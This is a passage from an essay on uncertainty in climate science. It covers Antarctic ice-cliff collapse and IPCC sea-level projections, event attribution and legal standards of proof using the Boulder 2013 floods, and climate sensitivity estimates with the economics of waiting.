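A second process, marine ice-cliff instability, would be faster. If an ice shelf broke up quickly, it could leave a cliff of ice standing in the sea. Above a certain height, the cliff would collapse under its own weight. If the ice behind it were as tall, the new cliff would collapse too, and the process would continue inland. Nobody has directly observed this runaway collapse.

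*The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable* (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how projections for the ice sheet have changed. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard assumed that ice cliffs would begin to fail when they stood 80 metres above the water, and would retreat by up to 10 metres a day. With very high emissions, their model projected that Antarctica would add up to a metre to sea level by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2300. They later reduced these figures to about 35 centimetres and 9 metres.

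### The fifth and sixth reports

The IPCC's fifth report, in 2013, included changes in ice flow in its sea-level projections. It gave a "likely" rise of 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100 in the highest-emissions scenario, well above the 2007 range. It said that only the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea substantially more this century, and assigned medium confidence to the estimate that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre. This gave readers a rough idea of how large the danger was, although the main range did not include it.

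In 2021 the sixth report separated its "likely" range more clearly from less certain projections. For very high emissions, the likely range was 63 centimetres to 1.01 metres by 2100. The report also published a low-confidence projection, based partly on a survey of experts and partly on a model in which ice cliffs collapse, and warned that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. In this projection the rise could exceed 15 metres by 2300, which Morlighem and colleagues put at three times the other projections.

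The IPCC calls such an outcome a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline. The name is misleading because the panel uses it both for outcomes it considers improbable and for outcomes whose probability it does not know well. A coastal planner might reasonably ignore a two-metre rise that experts had shown to be very improbable, but would have more reason to leave room for a higher wall if experts had been unable to assess the probability.

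### Whether ice cliffs will collapse this century

Morlighem and colleagues tested cliff collapse at Thwaites with three separate ice-sheet models. They replaced the 2016 rule with one from more detailed simulations of breaking ice. Under the new rule, only cliffs taller than 135 metres fail, and the taller they are, the faster they collapse. They removed the whole floating shelf at once, to leave the tallest possible cliff, and ran the models for 100 years. The glacier's front stayed close to where it began.

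Most of the cliff was lower than 135 metres, and two effects protected the rest. Without the shelf, the glacier sped up by as much as 3 kilometres a year, so new ice usually arrived at least as fast as the cliff could lose it. The faster flow also stretched the ice and thinned it by 100 metres a year or more, which lowered the cliff.

In a second experiment the team forced the grounding line back a kilometre a year for 50 years, into the deep basin behind Thwaites, and then removed the shelf. Long stretches of cliff stood above the limit, but the retreat still stopped within a few years. To start a runaway collapse in the region, the researchers had to make the cliffs break up 25 times as fast.

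The experiments used the most dangerous settings in most respects, but not for the rule that determines when ice cliffs break. The scientists who devised that rule regard it as conservative, since real cliffs might fail at lower heights. The experiments also omitted the ordinary calving of large icebergs. The result makes a runaway collapse this century look much less likely but does not exclude it.

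In *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, Sun and Gudmundsson (2026) reran the 2016 rule in a more finely detailed model. Tall cliffs on fast-flowing glaciers retreated at first, but the ice soon slumped and the retreat reversed. On slow-moving ice, the rule produced retreat in places where cliffs above 80 metres already stand and are not retreating. This mismatch with the real coast is stronger evidence against the rule than a disagreement between models. Gudmundsson also worked on the 2024 study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

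Neither study shows that Thwaites is safe, because the slower instability at the grounding line could still happen over several centuries. Other recent work has raised estimates of ordinary ice loss. In October 2026, UC Irvine's *Melting of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier worse than thought* described a model that allows for more contact between warm sea water and the underside of the ice. It projects that Thwaites will add up to 3 centimetres to sea level by 2100, twice previous estimates, even if the climate warms no further. Another study, described by PreventionWeb, suggests that by 2067 Thwaites could be losing ice as fast as all of Antarctica does now.

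Estimates of how much cliff collapse will raise sea level this century have fallen by much more than the estimates for melting have risen. A planner who relied on the 2016 projection would have allowed for up to a metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica, most of which now looks doubtful.

### The claim that scientists avoid drama

Brysse and colleagues think the 2007 projection reflects a wider tendency among scientists to err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They argue that scientists value restraint and objectivity, so a dramatic claim feels unprofessional even when the evidence supports it, and that attacks from climate sceptics add to this caution.

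They illustrate the pressure with a story about the ozone layer. In February 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of a chlorine compound over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole might open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds needed for the chemical reactions did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after a long cold spell, an Arctic hole did open, comparable to some Antarctic ones.

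The main evidence for a bias comes from comparing old projections with observations. The IPCC's third report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than the models had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections had yet included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. compared three earlier reports with observations and found that sea level had risen faster than two of them projected. The first report had projected too large a rise in both sea level and temperature.

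This evidence is suggestive, but it covers few quantities and short periods. The fourth report estimated that natural variability might account for about 1 millimetre a year of the rise between 1993 and 2003, which would remove most of the gap. The models' shortfall since 1961 is harder to explain that way, though Rahmstorf conceded that it might fall within the margins of error. The later reports were about right on temperature. Brysse and colleagues also found that the IPCC's statements on hurricanes were close to those of an independent group of experts, and slightly more forceful.

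An aversion to drama is also only one possible explanation for low projections. If scientists omit whatever they cannot calculate, and most of what they omit would make matters worse, their projections will be too low even if they don't fear sounding alarmist. This explanation fits the fourth report better. The report included high estimates of climate sensitivity, which were alarming but came from models, and omitted rapid ice loss, for which scientists had no model.

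Interviews offer some support for the psychological explanation. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those the IPCC published. But this is one scientist's impression, and checking it would require a record of what those scientists privately believed.

### Errors in the other direction

The false 2035 date for the melting of the Himalayan glaciers shows that the IPCC can also exaggerate. The 2007 volume on impacts took the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a magazine article and not on published research. The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010 and admitted that its standards of evidence had not been properly applied.

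Anderegg and colleagues compare this mistake with the sea-level projection. They treat the glacier date as a possible false alarm and the low sea-level range as a possible missed harm, and conclude that scientists are so anxious to avoid false alarms that they may miss more harms. The glacier mistake became a scandal, although Resilience's *Journalists examine teapot tempests as real glaciers melt* notes that the major newspapers had not thought the 2035 claim worth reporting before it turned out to be wrong. The sea-level range reached a large audience, mostly without its caveat, and few people treated the omission as an error.

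However, the two cases are not a fair test of whether scientists tend to overstate or understate risk. The glacier date came from a failure to check a source, and the same carelessness could as easily have produced a date that was too late. The sea-level range came from a considered decision about incomplete evidence.

The use of RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, is a more serious counterexample because it affected far more research. In this scenario, the world burns about five times as much coal by the end of the century. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many papers and news reports called it "business as usual", as though the world would follow it without new policies. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because clean energy had become cheap and coal use was no longer growing as the scenario required.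 In its sixth report, the IPCC agreed that such high emissions had become unlikely.

Researchers have good reasons to keep using the scenario. A large change in climate is easier to distinguish from natural variability, and thawing permafrost could raise carbon dioxide to the same concentration even if human emissions were lower. Presenting the results as the expected future is a mistake. Brysse and colleagues came close to making it when they counted the rapid growth of emissions before the 2008 financial crisis as evidence that scientists had been too cautious.

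The projections of a metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2100 and of 15 metres by 2300 both assumed very high emissions and collapsing ice cliffs. Treating either as a forecast would have meant accepting two doubtful assumptions. But treating 59 centimetres as the upper limit on sea-level rise in 2007 would have ignored a real risk.

### Whether leaving out the unknown is neutral

Leaving a contribution out of a sea-level total has the same effect as setting it to zero, even if the omission seems cautious because scientists cannot quantify the contribution. In 2007 the IPCC included no change in the rate of extra ice flow. Its own alternatives ranged from 2 centimetres less to 20 centimetres more, with no upper limit, so zero was close to the most favourable assumption available.

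The effect on a decision can be large. Suppose a town's sea wall can cope with a rise of 59 centimetres, and emissions follow the warmest scenario. If the town treats the model range as a range of probabilities, the chance of a higher rise is about 5 per cent. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that faster ice flow adds another 20 centimetres. In that case the wall will fail if everything else adds more than 39 centimetres, which is roughly an even chance because the best estimates total 40. The overall probability of failure is then:

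(0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 14%

If the town's action threshold is 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, it should raise the wall. It would decide not to if its risk estimate left out ice flow.

The one-in-five figure is invented, and the IPCC had good reason not to publish invented numbers. Readers give figures in IPCC tables an authority that the IPCC may not have intended, as they did with the 59 centimetres. The first estimate for cliff collapse also supports this caution, because the researchers who produced it later cut it by about two-thirds. If the IPCC had added a metre to its main range in 2016, it would have had to remove most of that metre later.

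But the IPCC could have avoided the false reassurance without inventing a number. It could have called 59 centimetres the top of a partial estimate, or printed a separate line for the ice sheets, as it did in 2021. The separate line has been useful because researchers can now lower their estimates of sea-level rise from collapsing ice cliffs without changing the "likely" range.

The same rule would exaggerate a danger if the missing part would reduce it. For example, a forecast of flood damage will be too high if it leaves out future sea walls because nobody can predict which towns will build them. In West Antarctica, the IPCC could not say how much the missing part would add to sea level, but it knew that part was far more likely to raise the sea than to lower it.

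## Extreme weather and the burden of proof

Projections of sea level concern the coming century, but after a flood or a heatwave, people want to know whether climate change caused it. Such events also occurred before humans warmed the planet, so scientists usually ask how much human influence changed the chance of one happening. Some courts have a rule for reaching a verdict based on that change.

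### How scientists attribute a single event

Peter Stott of the UK Met Office, Myles Allen of Oxford University and their colleagues developed the usual four-step method in the early 2000s.

1. Define the event, for example as five days of autumn rain that total at least as much as fell in the flood. The area, the number of days and the threshold can all affect the answer.
2. Estimate the probability of the event in today's climate, from weather records or from many runs of a climate model.
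3. Estimate its probability in a climate without human influence. Modellers remove the added greenhouse gases and the warming of the sea that they caused. Researchers who use records estimate how the probability has changed as the planet has warmed, and work back to a cooler year.
4. Divide the first probability by the second to get the risk ratio:

   risk ratio = probability today / probability without human influence

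Suppose a team simulates 1,000 autumns in today's climate and 1,000 in a climate without human influence, and the flood rain occurs in 30 of the first set and 20 of the second. The risk ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that human influence made no difference to the chance of such rain, and a ratio below 1 would mean it made the rain less likely. Lloyd and Oreskes (2019), in *Climate Change Attribution*, cite a study by Sophie Lewis and David Karoly, who found that human influence had made a record hot summer like Australia's in 2013 about five times as likely.

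### The doubling rule

In the invented example, 20 of the 30 floods in today's climate would be expected without human influence and 10 are extra. The probability that any one of these floods is extra is therefore 10 in 30, or 33 per cent. This is the probability that human influence was a necessary cause, meaning that the flood would not have happened without it, and it equals 1 − 1/(risk ratio). At any risk ratio above 2, this probability exceeds 50 per cent, so human influence was more likely than not a necessary cause.

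Civil courts ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Lloyd and colleagues report that claimants in US injury cases have met this test by showing that the conduct doubled the risk. The rule is meant for harm that has already occurred, whereas the Peruvian flood claim against the energy company RWE concerned future damage.

The rule produces odd results when many people are harmed. If floods with a risk ratio of 1.5 hit 30 towns, about 10 would have stayed dry without human influence, but all 30 would lose in court. With a ratio of 3, about 20 would have stayed dry, and all 30 would win.

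The formula also assumes that human influence never prevents a flood of this kind. If human influence prevents some floods and causes others, the two effects partly cancel in the ratio, and the formula gives only the minimum probability that human influence caused a particular flood. A ratio above 2 is therefore good evidence for the claimant, but the claimant may still be right if the ratio is lower.

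### What each standard concludes from a ratio of 1.5

With only 30 floods in one set of simulations and 20 in the other, chance could explain much of the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.9 to 2.6. Someone who trusted the model and began with no view about the ratio would think it about 92 per cent likely to be above 1 and about 16 per cent likely to be above 2.

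| Standard of proof | Claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Significance at the 5 per cent level | Human influence changed the chance of such a flood | Fails, because the interval includes 1 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt, taken as 95 per cent | Human influence raised the chance | Narrowly fails, at 92 per cent |
| The IPCC's "very likely" | Human influence raised the chance | Passes, at 92 per cent |
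| Balance of probabilities | Human influence raised the chance | Passes easily |
| Balance of probabilities | This flood would not have happened without human influence | Fails, at 33 per cent |

The claimant loses on the last line because the ratio is too small, and more data would not necessarily help. If the team simulated a million autumns in each climate and counted 30,000 floods with human influence and 20,000 without it, the interval would narrow to about 1.47–1.53. That result would meet every scientific standard for showing that human influence had raised the risk, but the probability that it caused this flood would still be 33 per cent.

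A town planner has to decide whether to build flood defences. Suppose each flood costs £50 million. If the chance of a flood is 2 per cent a year, the average loss is £1 million a year, and at 3 per cent it is £1.5 million. Defences that cost £1.2 million a year and prevent all the damage are worth building at 3 per cent but not at 2 per cent. A planner who treated "not significant" as "no change" would use the 2 per cent figure and leave the town unprotected, although 3 per cent is the better estimate.

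### The Boulder floods

In September 2013, about 17 inches (430 millimetres) of rain fell in eight days in and around Boulder, Colorado, where September usually brings less than two inches. The floods killed at least nine people and caused more than $2 billion in damage.

Hoerling, Wolter and colleagues (2014), in *Northeast Colorado Extreme Rains Interpreted in a Climate Change Context*, concluded that climate change had probably made extreme five-day September rain in the region less likely. According to *Rising atmospheric moisture from global warming not to blame* (2014), an article from the US weather agency NOAA, they used a climate model to simulate more than 10,000 five-day September rainfall events for 1871–1900 and as many for 1983–2012. In the simulations, the air held more moisture in the later period, but heavy rain was no more frequent or intense.

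Klaus Wolter, one of the team, explained that moisture is necessary but not sufficient for such rain. The heaviest rain comes when winds from the east push damp air up the steep slopes near Boulder, and the remnants of tropical storms sometimes bring such winds. If those systems are becoming rarer, or if warmer air higher up is stopping damp air from rising, heavy rain could become less frequent even as moisture increases. Neither explanation had been tested. Martin Hoerling told Climate Central (2014) that Colorado seemed to be one of the few places in the world where such rain was becoming less likely.

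*Diagnosing conditional anthropogenic contributions to heavy Colorado rainfall in September 2013* (Pall, Patricola and colleagues, 2017) examines how much rain the same weather pattern would have brought in a cooler climate. The researchers ran a detailed regional model 101 times with the observed large-scale weather, and another 101 times after subtracting an estimate of human-caused warming and moistening. Human influence increased the week's rain by 30 per cent. The rain reached the observed total in 54 per cent of the runs with human influence and 27 per cent of those without, a ratio of 2.0. This ratio varied with the rainfall threshold, so they claimed only that it was at least 1.3.

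The air over the region was 1.3°C warmer in the runs with human influence, which let it hold about 9 per cent more water vapour. The rest of the increase came from changes in the storm itself. As the extra vapour condensed, it released heat, which strengthened the rising air and drew in more moisture.

Between these two studies, Eden, Wolter and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-method attribution analysis of extreme precipitation in Boulder, Colorado*, used two climate models and records from 116 weather stations to examine the heaviest rain at any time of year.

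| Study | Comparison | Risk ratio (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eden and colleagues, station records | One-day rain, climate of 2013 against 1915 | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0) |
| Eden and colleagues, station records | Five-day rain, climate of 2013 against 1915 | 1.9 (1.1 to 4.1) |
| Eden and colleagues, one climate model | Five-day rain, with and without human influence | 0.72 (0.25 to 1.22) |
| Pall and colleagues | Seven-day rain, given the same weather pattern | 2.0 (at least 1.3) |

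The station records suggest that five-day downpours have become more common, but neither climate model showed a clear increase. Eden and colleagues concluded that one-day extremes had probably become modestly more likely, but they could not detect a change in five-day extremes. Wolter worked on both this study and Hoerling's, so the two studies were not fully independent.

### How both results can be right

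Hoerling's team estimated how often such rain occurs, while Pall's team estimated how much rain falls once the weather pattern is in place. If only one kind of weather pattern can cause the flood, the two are related by multiplication:

chance of flood rain = chance of the pattern × chance of flood rain given the pattern

Suppose that without human influence the pattern would occur in 2 per cent of Septembers and bring flood rain 27 per cent of the time, as in Pall's simulations. The chance of a flood in any September would be 0.54 per cent. Now suppose human influence halves the frequency of the pattern, to 1 per cent, but doubles the chance that it brings flood rain, to 54 per cent. The chance of a flood is still 0.54 per cent, so the risk ratio is 1, even though human influence has made the storms wetter.

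Nobody has shown that the weather pattern became half as common. Pall and colleagues assumed that it would have been much the same without human influence, and state that their method cannot show whether its frequency changed. Hoerling's model could estimate that frequency, but it did not reproduce the observed rainfall or the unusual moisture of September 2013, perhaps because it was too coarse. The two results are compatible, but either could be wrong.

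News reports blurred the distinction. KUNC's *Climate Change Unlikely To Have Caused 2013 Colorado Floods* (2014) reported that scientists had concluded climate change made the event neither more likely nor worse. Hoerling's simulations could support the first claim, but they provided little evidence about whether climate change had made this storm worse. His study appeared in an annual American Meteorological Society report on extreme weather. According to an extract in Coyote Gulch's *Explaining Extreme Events of 2013 from a Climate Perspective* (2014), when scientists fail to identify a human influence, any influence there is cannot be distinguished from natural variability, which is a much weaker claim than that there was none.

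### The storyline method

In 2015 Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd proposed that scientists should often take the weather pattern as given and ask how warming changed its effects. Shepherd calls this the storyline approach and compares it to investigating an accident. An investigator tries to work out how speed, ice and worn tyres contributed to one crash, without estimating how often cars crash on that road.

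The case for the method is that scientists understand how warming affects heat and moisture well, but know much less about how it affects winds and storm tracks. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, whereas climate models often simulate winds and storm tracks badly. Calculating a risk ratio requires knowing both kinds of effect. Shepherd argues that if researchers allow properly for their uncertainty about the winds, they will often find no detectable effect, even when the extra moisture clearly made the storm worse.

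Lloyd and Oreskes defend the storyline method as a legitimate way to answer a different question. They also argue that the choice of method depends on which error society most wants to avoid. Drug regulators, for example, start by assuming that a drug has no benefit but does cause harm, and its maker must show otherwise on both counts. Lloyd and Oreskes think climate scientists worry too much about false alarms, given how serious a missed harm could be.

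Stott and other attribution scientists replied that a method limited to heat and moisture will nearly always indicate that humans made a storm worse. It could therefore exaggerate the human role where natural variability matters far more. They listed cases in which changes in the winds had offset the effect of extra moisture. The method also does not estimate how often such storms will come, which a town needs to know before it spends money on defences.

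Lloyd and Oreskes answer that those cases depend on the models whose treatment of winds is in dispute. This is a fair reply to a list of model results, but a weaker one for Boulder. Trenberth's team had suggested that the moisture came mainly from unusually warm water off the west coast of Mexico. Eden and colleagues used a reconstruction of the observed weather to trace the air back and found that the largest source was the Gulf of Mexico. They also concluded that an estimate based on moisture alone would have overstated the increase in risk.

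Taking the weather pattern as given is harmless if the question is only what happened in one storm, but it misleads readers who take the result as an estimate of overall risk, because that assumes the pattern's frequency has not changed. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range misled readers in a similar way. Allen has also warned that researchers can specify a storm's conditions so precisely that almost any change to the climate would make it less likely, and they would then find a human influence in any storm they studied. Pall and colleagues acknowledge this danger and partly address it by showing that the large-scale pattern hardly changed when they removed human influence.

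The difference could matter in court. Suppose a house in Boulder floods only if more than 350 millimetres of rain falls. The storm brought 430 millimetres. If the 30 per cent figure applied there, it would have brought about 330 without human influence. The owner can argue that emissions caused the damage, because without them the house would have stayed dry in this storm. The defendant can reply that emissions may have made such storms rarer, so the house was no more likely to flood than before. The doubling rule favours the defendant, even though the owner's argument better explains what happened in September 2013.

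### Who should have to prove what

The argument about storylines grew out of a 2011 exchange over the null hypothesis. In *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability*, Trenberth (2011) pointed out that attribution studies still began by assuming that humans had no influence. He argued that this had been reasonable until the IPCC's fourth report called warming "unequivocal" and "very likely" human-caused. He proposed reversing the assumption, so that anyone who denied a human influence on an event would have to disprove it.

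His main reason was that every storm now forms in a warmer and moister atmosphere. Tests that start by assuming no human influence therefore miss many real effects, especially where records are short or models are poor. Scientists then attribute the event to natural variability when they should conclude that their tools are inadequate.

Trenberth also noted a difficulty with his own proposal. Rainfall varies so much that a study may be unable to reject either "no change" or "a 5 per cent increase", in which case whichever hypothesis the researchers start with will survive. He thought it more useful to estimate the size of the human contribution than to test whether there was one.

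Curry (2011) objected to using any null hypothesis for attribution. Almost everyone accepts that humans have some influence on climate, so rejecting "no influence" proves very little and doesn't show that humans caused most of the warming. But testing "most" against "less than half" gives too much weight to the difference between 51 and 49 per cent. She wanted scientists to debate how large the human influence was compared with natural variability. She also warned that reversing the null hypothesis might redirect research and funding towards disproving dangerous climate change.

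Allen (2011), in *In defense of the traditional null hypothesis*, wanted to keep the usual null hypothesis of no human influence. Human influence makes some weather events more likely and others less likely, and scientists need to find out which are which. If they always assumed an increase, they would be wrong about the events that have become rarer. He thought it was still worth testing, for example, whether human influence had raised the risk of an event at all and whether it had more than doubled that risk.

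Allen described Curry's proposal as abandoning hypothesis tests. Curry said this was a misreading, because she had objected only to their use in attribution. She and Trenberth disagree about much else, but both thought that scientists should concentrate on the size of the human influence.

The Boulder figures show why publishing the range is the best solution. In Eden's climate model, the risk ratio for five-day rain was between 0.25 and 1.22. The range includes 1, which means no change in risk, so those who assert a human influence can't prove it from these figures. Those who deny that human influence raised the risk by a fifth can't prove their claim either, because the range also includes 1.2. The range does show that a doubling of the risk is very unlikely in this model. A scientist can publish it without deciding who bears the burden of proof.

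But Allen was right that researchers can't assume which way the evidence will point. Trenberth's general argument about moisture justifies a prior expectation of heavier rain, which a researcher can combine with local evidence. The argument doesn't establish that rain has become heavier in a place where the winds may also have changed.

### Whether scientists demand more than courts

Lloyd and colleagues apply the argument about burdens to lawsuits. If climate scientists report only findings that meet a stricter standard of proof than civil courts require, a judge may never hear evidence strong enough for the court, and an expert for the defence can truthfully say that scientists have not proved the link to climate change. People with a good claim could lose as a result.

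They want scientists to report what the evidence supports at several standards of proof, not to accept weaker evidence as the final word. They regard the doubling rule as a separate safeguard that would protect defendants from weak claims even if scientists reported at the lower standard.

They are less convincing when they say that attribution studies presented in court typically have confidence levels above 90 per cent, far more than the law requires. A study can find with 90 per cent confidence that human influence raised the risk without showing that it doubled the risk, as in the example with a ratio of 1.5. They also suggest that the IPCC's "medium confidence" is broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", although the IPCC tells its authors not to read confidence levels as probabilities.

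The best-known objection predates the paper. In a 2015 newspaper article, Oreskes, one of the paper's four authors, compared the 95 per cent rule to refusing a good bet. Schachtman (2015) replied in *Playing Dumb on Statistical Significance* that a 95 per cent confidence interval is not a 95 per cent burden of proof. The figure is not the probability that a claim must reach before scientists accept it. He added that intervals measure only random error, and that bad data and biased studies are often a greater problem.

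Nathan Schachtman is a lawyer who has mostly defended companies, including drug manufacturers, against injury claims. His clients benefit when courts demand strong evidence, but his statistical point is correct.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo republished Schachtman's criticism of Oreskes in *Significance Levels are Made a Whipping Boy on Climate Change Evidence*, but agreed with only part of it. She took Oreskes to be discussing an informal standard for reaching conclusions about policy, where background knowledge and costs properly count. In the comments she conceded that the betting analogy contained the mistake Schachtman described.

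In the same discussion, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who has testified for claimants in cases against manufacturers, wrote that defence lawyers often present a p-value above 0.05 as evidence that a product is harmless. Schachtman agreed that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not justify accepting it. Oreskes had described the statistics wrongly, but she was right to fear that courts and officials would treat a failure to pass a strict test as reassurance.

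Her critics' correction also leaves intact the main argument of Lloyd and colleagues, that a civil court should not require statistical significance. Such a court needs to find the most probable answer more than it needs to avoid false alarms. If it required the whole 95 per cent interval for the risk ratio to lie above 2, rather than only the best estimate, the best estimate would have to be about 3.5, given the same relative uncertainty as in the earlier example. Claimants with best estimates between 2 and 3.5 would then lose only because the court had used the wrong standard. A change in scientists' reporting would make little difference to claimants with best estimates below 2, because the doubling rule would still bar their claims.

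### Rapid attribution studies

The early Boulder studies took one to four years to appear. Research groups now often publish within days or weeks, while the public and the press are still interested. According to Lloyd and Oreskes, when no results are available in that time, scientists tell reporters that they cannot say whether climate change played a part, and many people conclude that it didn't.

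World Weather Attribution, an international group of researchers, estimated in January 2025 that human-caused warming had made the hot, dry and windy conditions behind that month's Los Angeles fires about 35 per cent more likely. That is a risk ratio of 1.35, which implies a 26 per cent probability that those conditions would not have occurred without the warming. The estimate was uncertain, and the group relied partly on several kinds of evidence pointing in the same direction. A homeowner who sued over the fires would fall well short of the doubling rule on this figure.

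Heat usually gives clearer results. In July 2025 researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that a ten-day heatwave had killed about 2,300 people in 12 European cities, and that about 1,500 of them would not have died without climate change. That is 65 per cent of the deaths, which would satisfy the doubling rule. Official counts were not yet available, so the team based its estimates on earlier research into how mortality rises with temperature.

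Critics such as Roger Pielke Jr. object that these groups publicise their results before peer review, and that some of the work is designed to support lawsuits. The groups reply that their methods have already passed peer review, and that they also publish studies that find little or no human influence. A reviewed method can still give a poor answer if the model is unsuitable or the event is badly defined, and a team working in a hurry has less time to notice these problems. Groups also tend to study the most damaging disasters, so their results are not a fair sample of how climate change affects weather in general.

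The speed of a study matters more for some types of event than for others. Models simulate large heatwaves fairly well, and a later study is unlikely to reverse the finding that warming made one more likely. Heavy rain in mountains is much harder to simulate. A rapid study of the Boulder rain could have reported a clear result in either direction, with a ratio of 1.9 from the station records or 0.72 from a climate model.

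## Climate sensitivity: whether uncertainty is a reason to wait

How much more the planet warms depends on future emissions and on climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Scientists have argued about the value of climate sensitivity for more than forty years. Some people conclude that governments should wait for a better estimate before paying for deep cuts in emissions, while others think the uncertainty is a reason to cut sooner.

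### How the range narrowed

In 1979 the panel led by Jule Charney put climate sensitivity near 3°C, with a probable error of ±1.5°C. According to Santer and colleagues, the panel understood that clouds caused most of the spread. Warming changes both the low clouds that reflect sunlight and the high clouds that trap heat, and nobody could calculate the net effect reliably. The IPCC's "likely" range widened from 2 to 4.5°C in 2007 to 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013, making it as wide as the panel's range in 1979.

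The range narrowed when researchers formally combined different kinds of evidence. In 2020 a team led by Steven Sherwood used studies of individual processes such as cloud formation, the temperature record since about 1870, and evidence from two ancient climates. These were the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and a warm period in the Pliocene, about three million years ago. Each kind of evidence alone allows a wide range of values, but fewer values fit all three. If three independent lines of evidence each favour 3°C over 5°C by odds of 3 to 1, together they favour it by 27 to 1.

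Writing on Skeptical Science, the team gave a likely range of 2.6 to 4.1°C for climate sensitivity. They put the chance of a value below 2°C at under 5 per cent and above 4.5°C at 6 to 18 per cent. In 2021, the IPCC's sixth report adopted a similar likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with a central estimate of about 3°C, according to the newsletter writer justdean in *Climate sensitivity*.

### Why high values are harder to exclude

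Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and other feedbacks add to or reduce the warming. If feedbacks turn each degree of warming into a further f degrees, and those into more, the total is:

climate sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − f)

The economist Martin Weitzman uses this formula in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker had already applied it to the same problem.

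| Feedback f | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0°C |
| 0.5 | 2.4°C |
| 0.6 | 3.0°C |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C |
| 0.8 | 6.0°C |

Lowering the feedback factor f from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces climate sensitivity by 1°C, while raising it to 0.8 increases sensitivity by 3°C. Symmetric uncertainty in f therefore gives the distribution of sensitivity a long upper tail.

The temperature record also leaves climate sensitivity uncertain, because aerosol pollution has offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases. If it has offset a lot, sensitivity could be high. One of the 22 studies behind the IPCC's 2007 range set no upper limit on sensitivity.

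### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Recent research on ancient climates at first seemed to raise the estimate of climate sensitivity. New reconstructions showed that the Pliocene, when the air held roughly as much carbon dioxide as today, was about 4°C warmer than pre-industrial times, not 3°C. Taken at face value, this implied a sensitivity of nearly 5°C.

Cooper, Armour and colleagues argue in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (2026) that the same reconstructions support a lower figure. The Pliocene had smaller ice sheets, more vegetation and a different arrangement of land and sea. These differences warmed the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean more than carbon dioxide alone would have. The extra warmth there reduced low cloud, which warmed the whole planet further. Modern emissions would not have this effect, so carbon dioxide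 explains less of the Pliocene's warmth than researchers had assumed.

The team tested this with five atmospheric models. The most likely sensitivity fell from 3.7 to 2.7°C on the Pliocene evidence alone. When they made a similar correction for the ice age and added the other evidence, their best estimate was 2.8°C, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 4.0°C.

The upper limit depends partly on the prior. If the prior treats all values of sensitivity from 0 to 20°C as equally probable, instead of all values of the feedback, the top of the 90 per cent range rises from 4.0 to 4.6°C. Evidence from the Southern Ocean is sparse. The correction also assumes that today's ice sheets survive, but the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet could set off the same kind of amplification.

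Other researchers favour higher values. In *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, Gunnar Myhre describes a 2025 study of the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. The trend in satellite measurements may count against models with low sensitivity. This would raise the lower end of the range, which is compatible with Cooper's reduction of the upper end.

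The climate scientist James Hansen estimates 4 to 5°C, which is harder to reconcile with Cooper's estimate. According to justdean, Hansen relies mostly on ancient climates and on satellite records of how much sunlight the planet reflects. Cooper's correction weakens the argument from ancient climates but doesn't address the satellite records.

### The case for waiting

Governments can usually put off a decision until they know more, and that option has value. The action threshold set out earlier leaves it out, because it assumes that they must decide now or never. A power company that scraps a working coal plant can't get its money back if climate sensitivity turns out to be low. That money might instead have paid for hospitals, or for protection against a danger that proved more serious. Clean technology may also become cheaper, and people may find ways to adapt.

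The long delay before the benefits arrive strengthens this argument. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, calculates that a $100 benefit a century from now is worth about $14 today at a 2 per cent discount rate and about $2 at 4 per cent.

Someone can make this case without doubting the science, and can even accept that the expected benefits of acting exceed the costs. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not. If it is real, it will do £100 billion of damage. A programme costing £40 billion would prevent all of it, and none of the money is recoverable. Research will settle the question in ten years. Ignoring interest, the costs are:

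| Choice | Danger is real | Danger is not real | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | £100bn | £0 | £50bn |
| Act now | £40bn | £40bn | £40bn |
| Wait, then act if the danger is real | £40bn | £0 | £20bn |

Acting now is better than never acting, so the programme would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting is better still, because it avoids a 50 per cent chance of wasting £40 billion.

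### When emissions are irreversible too

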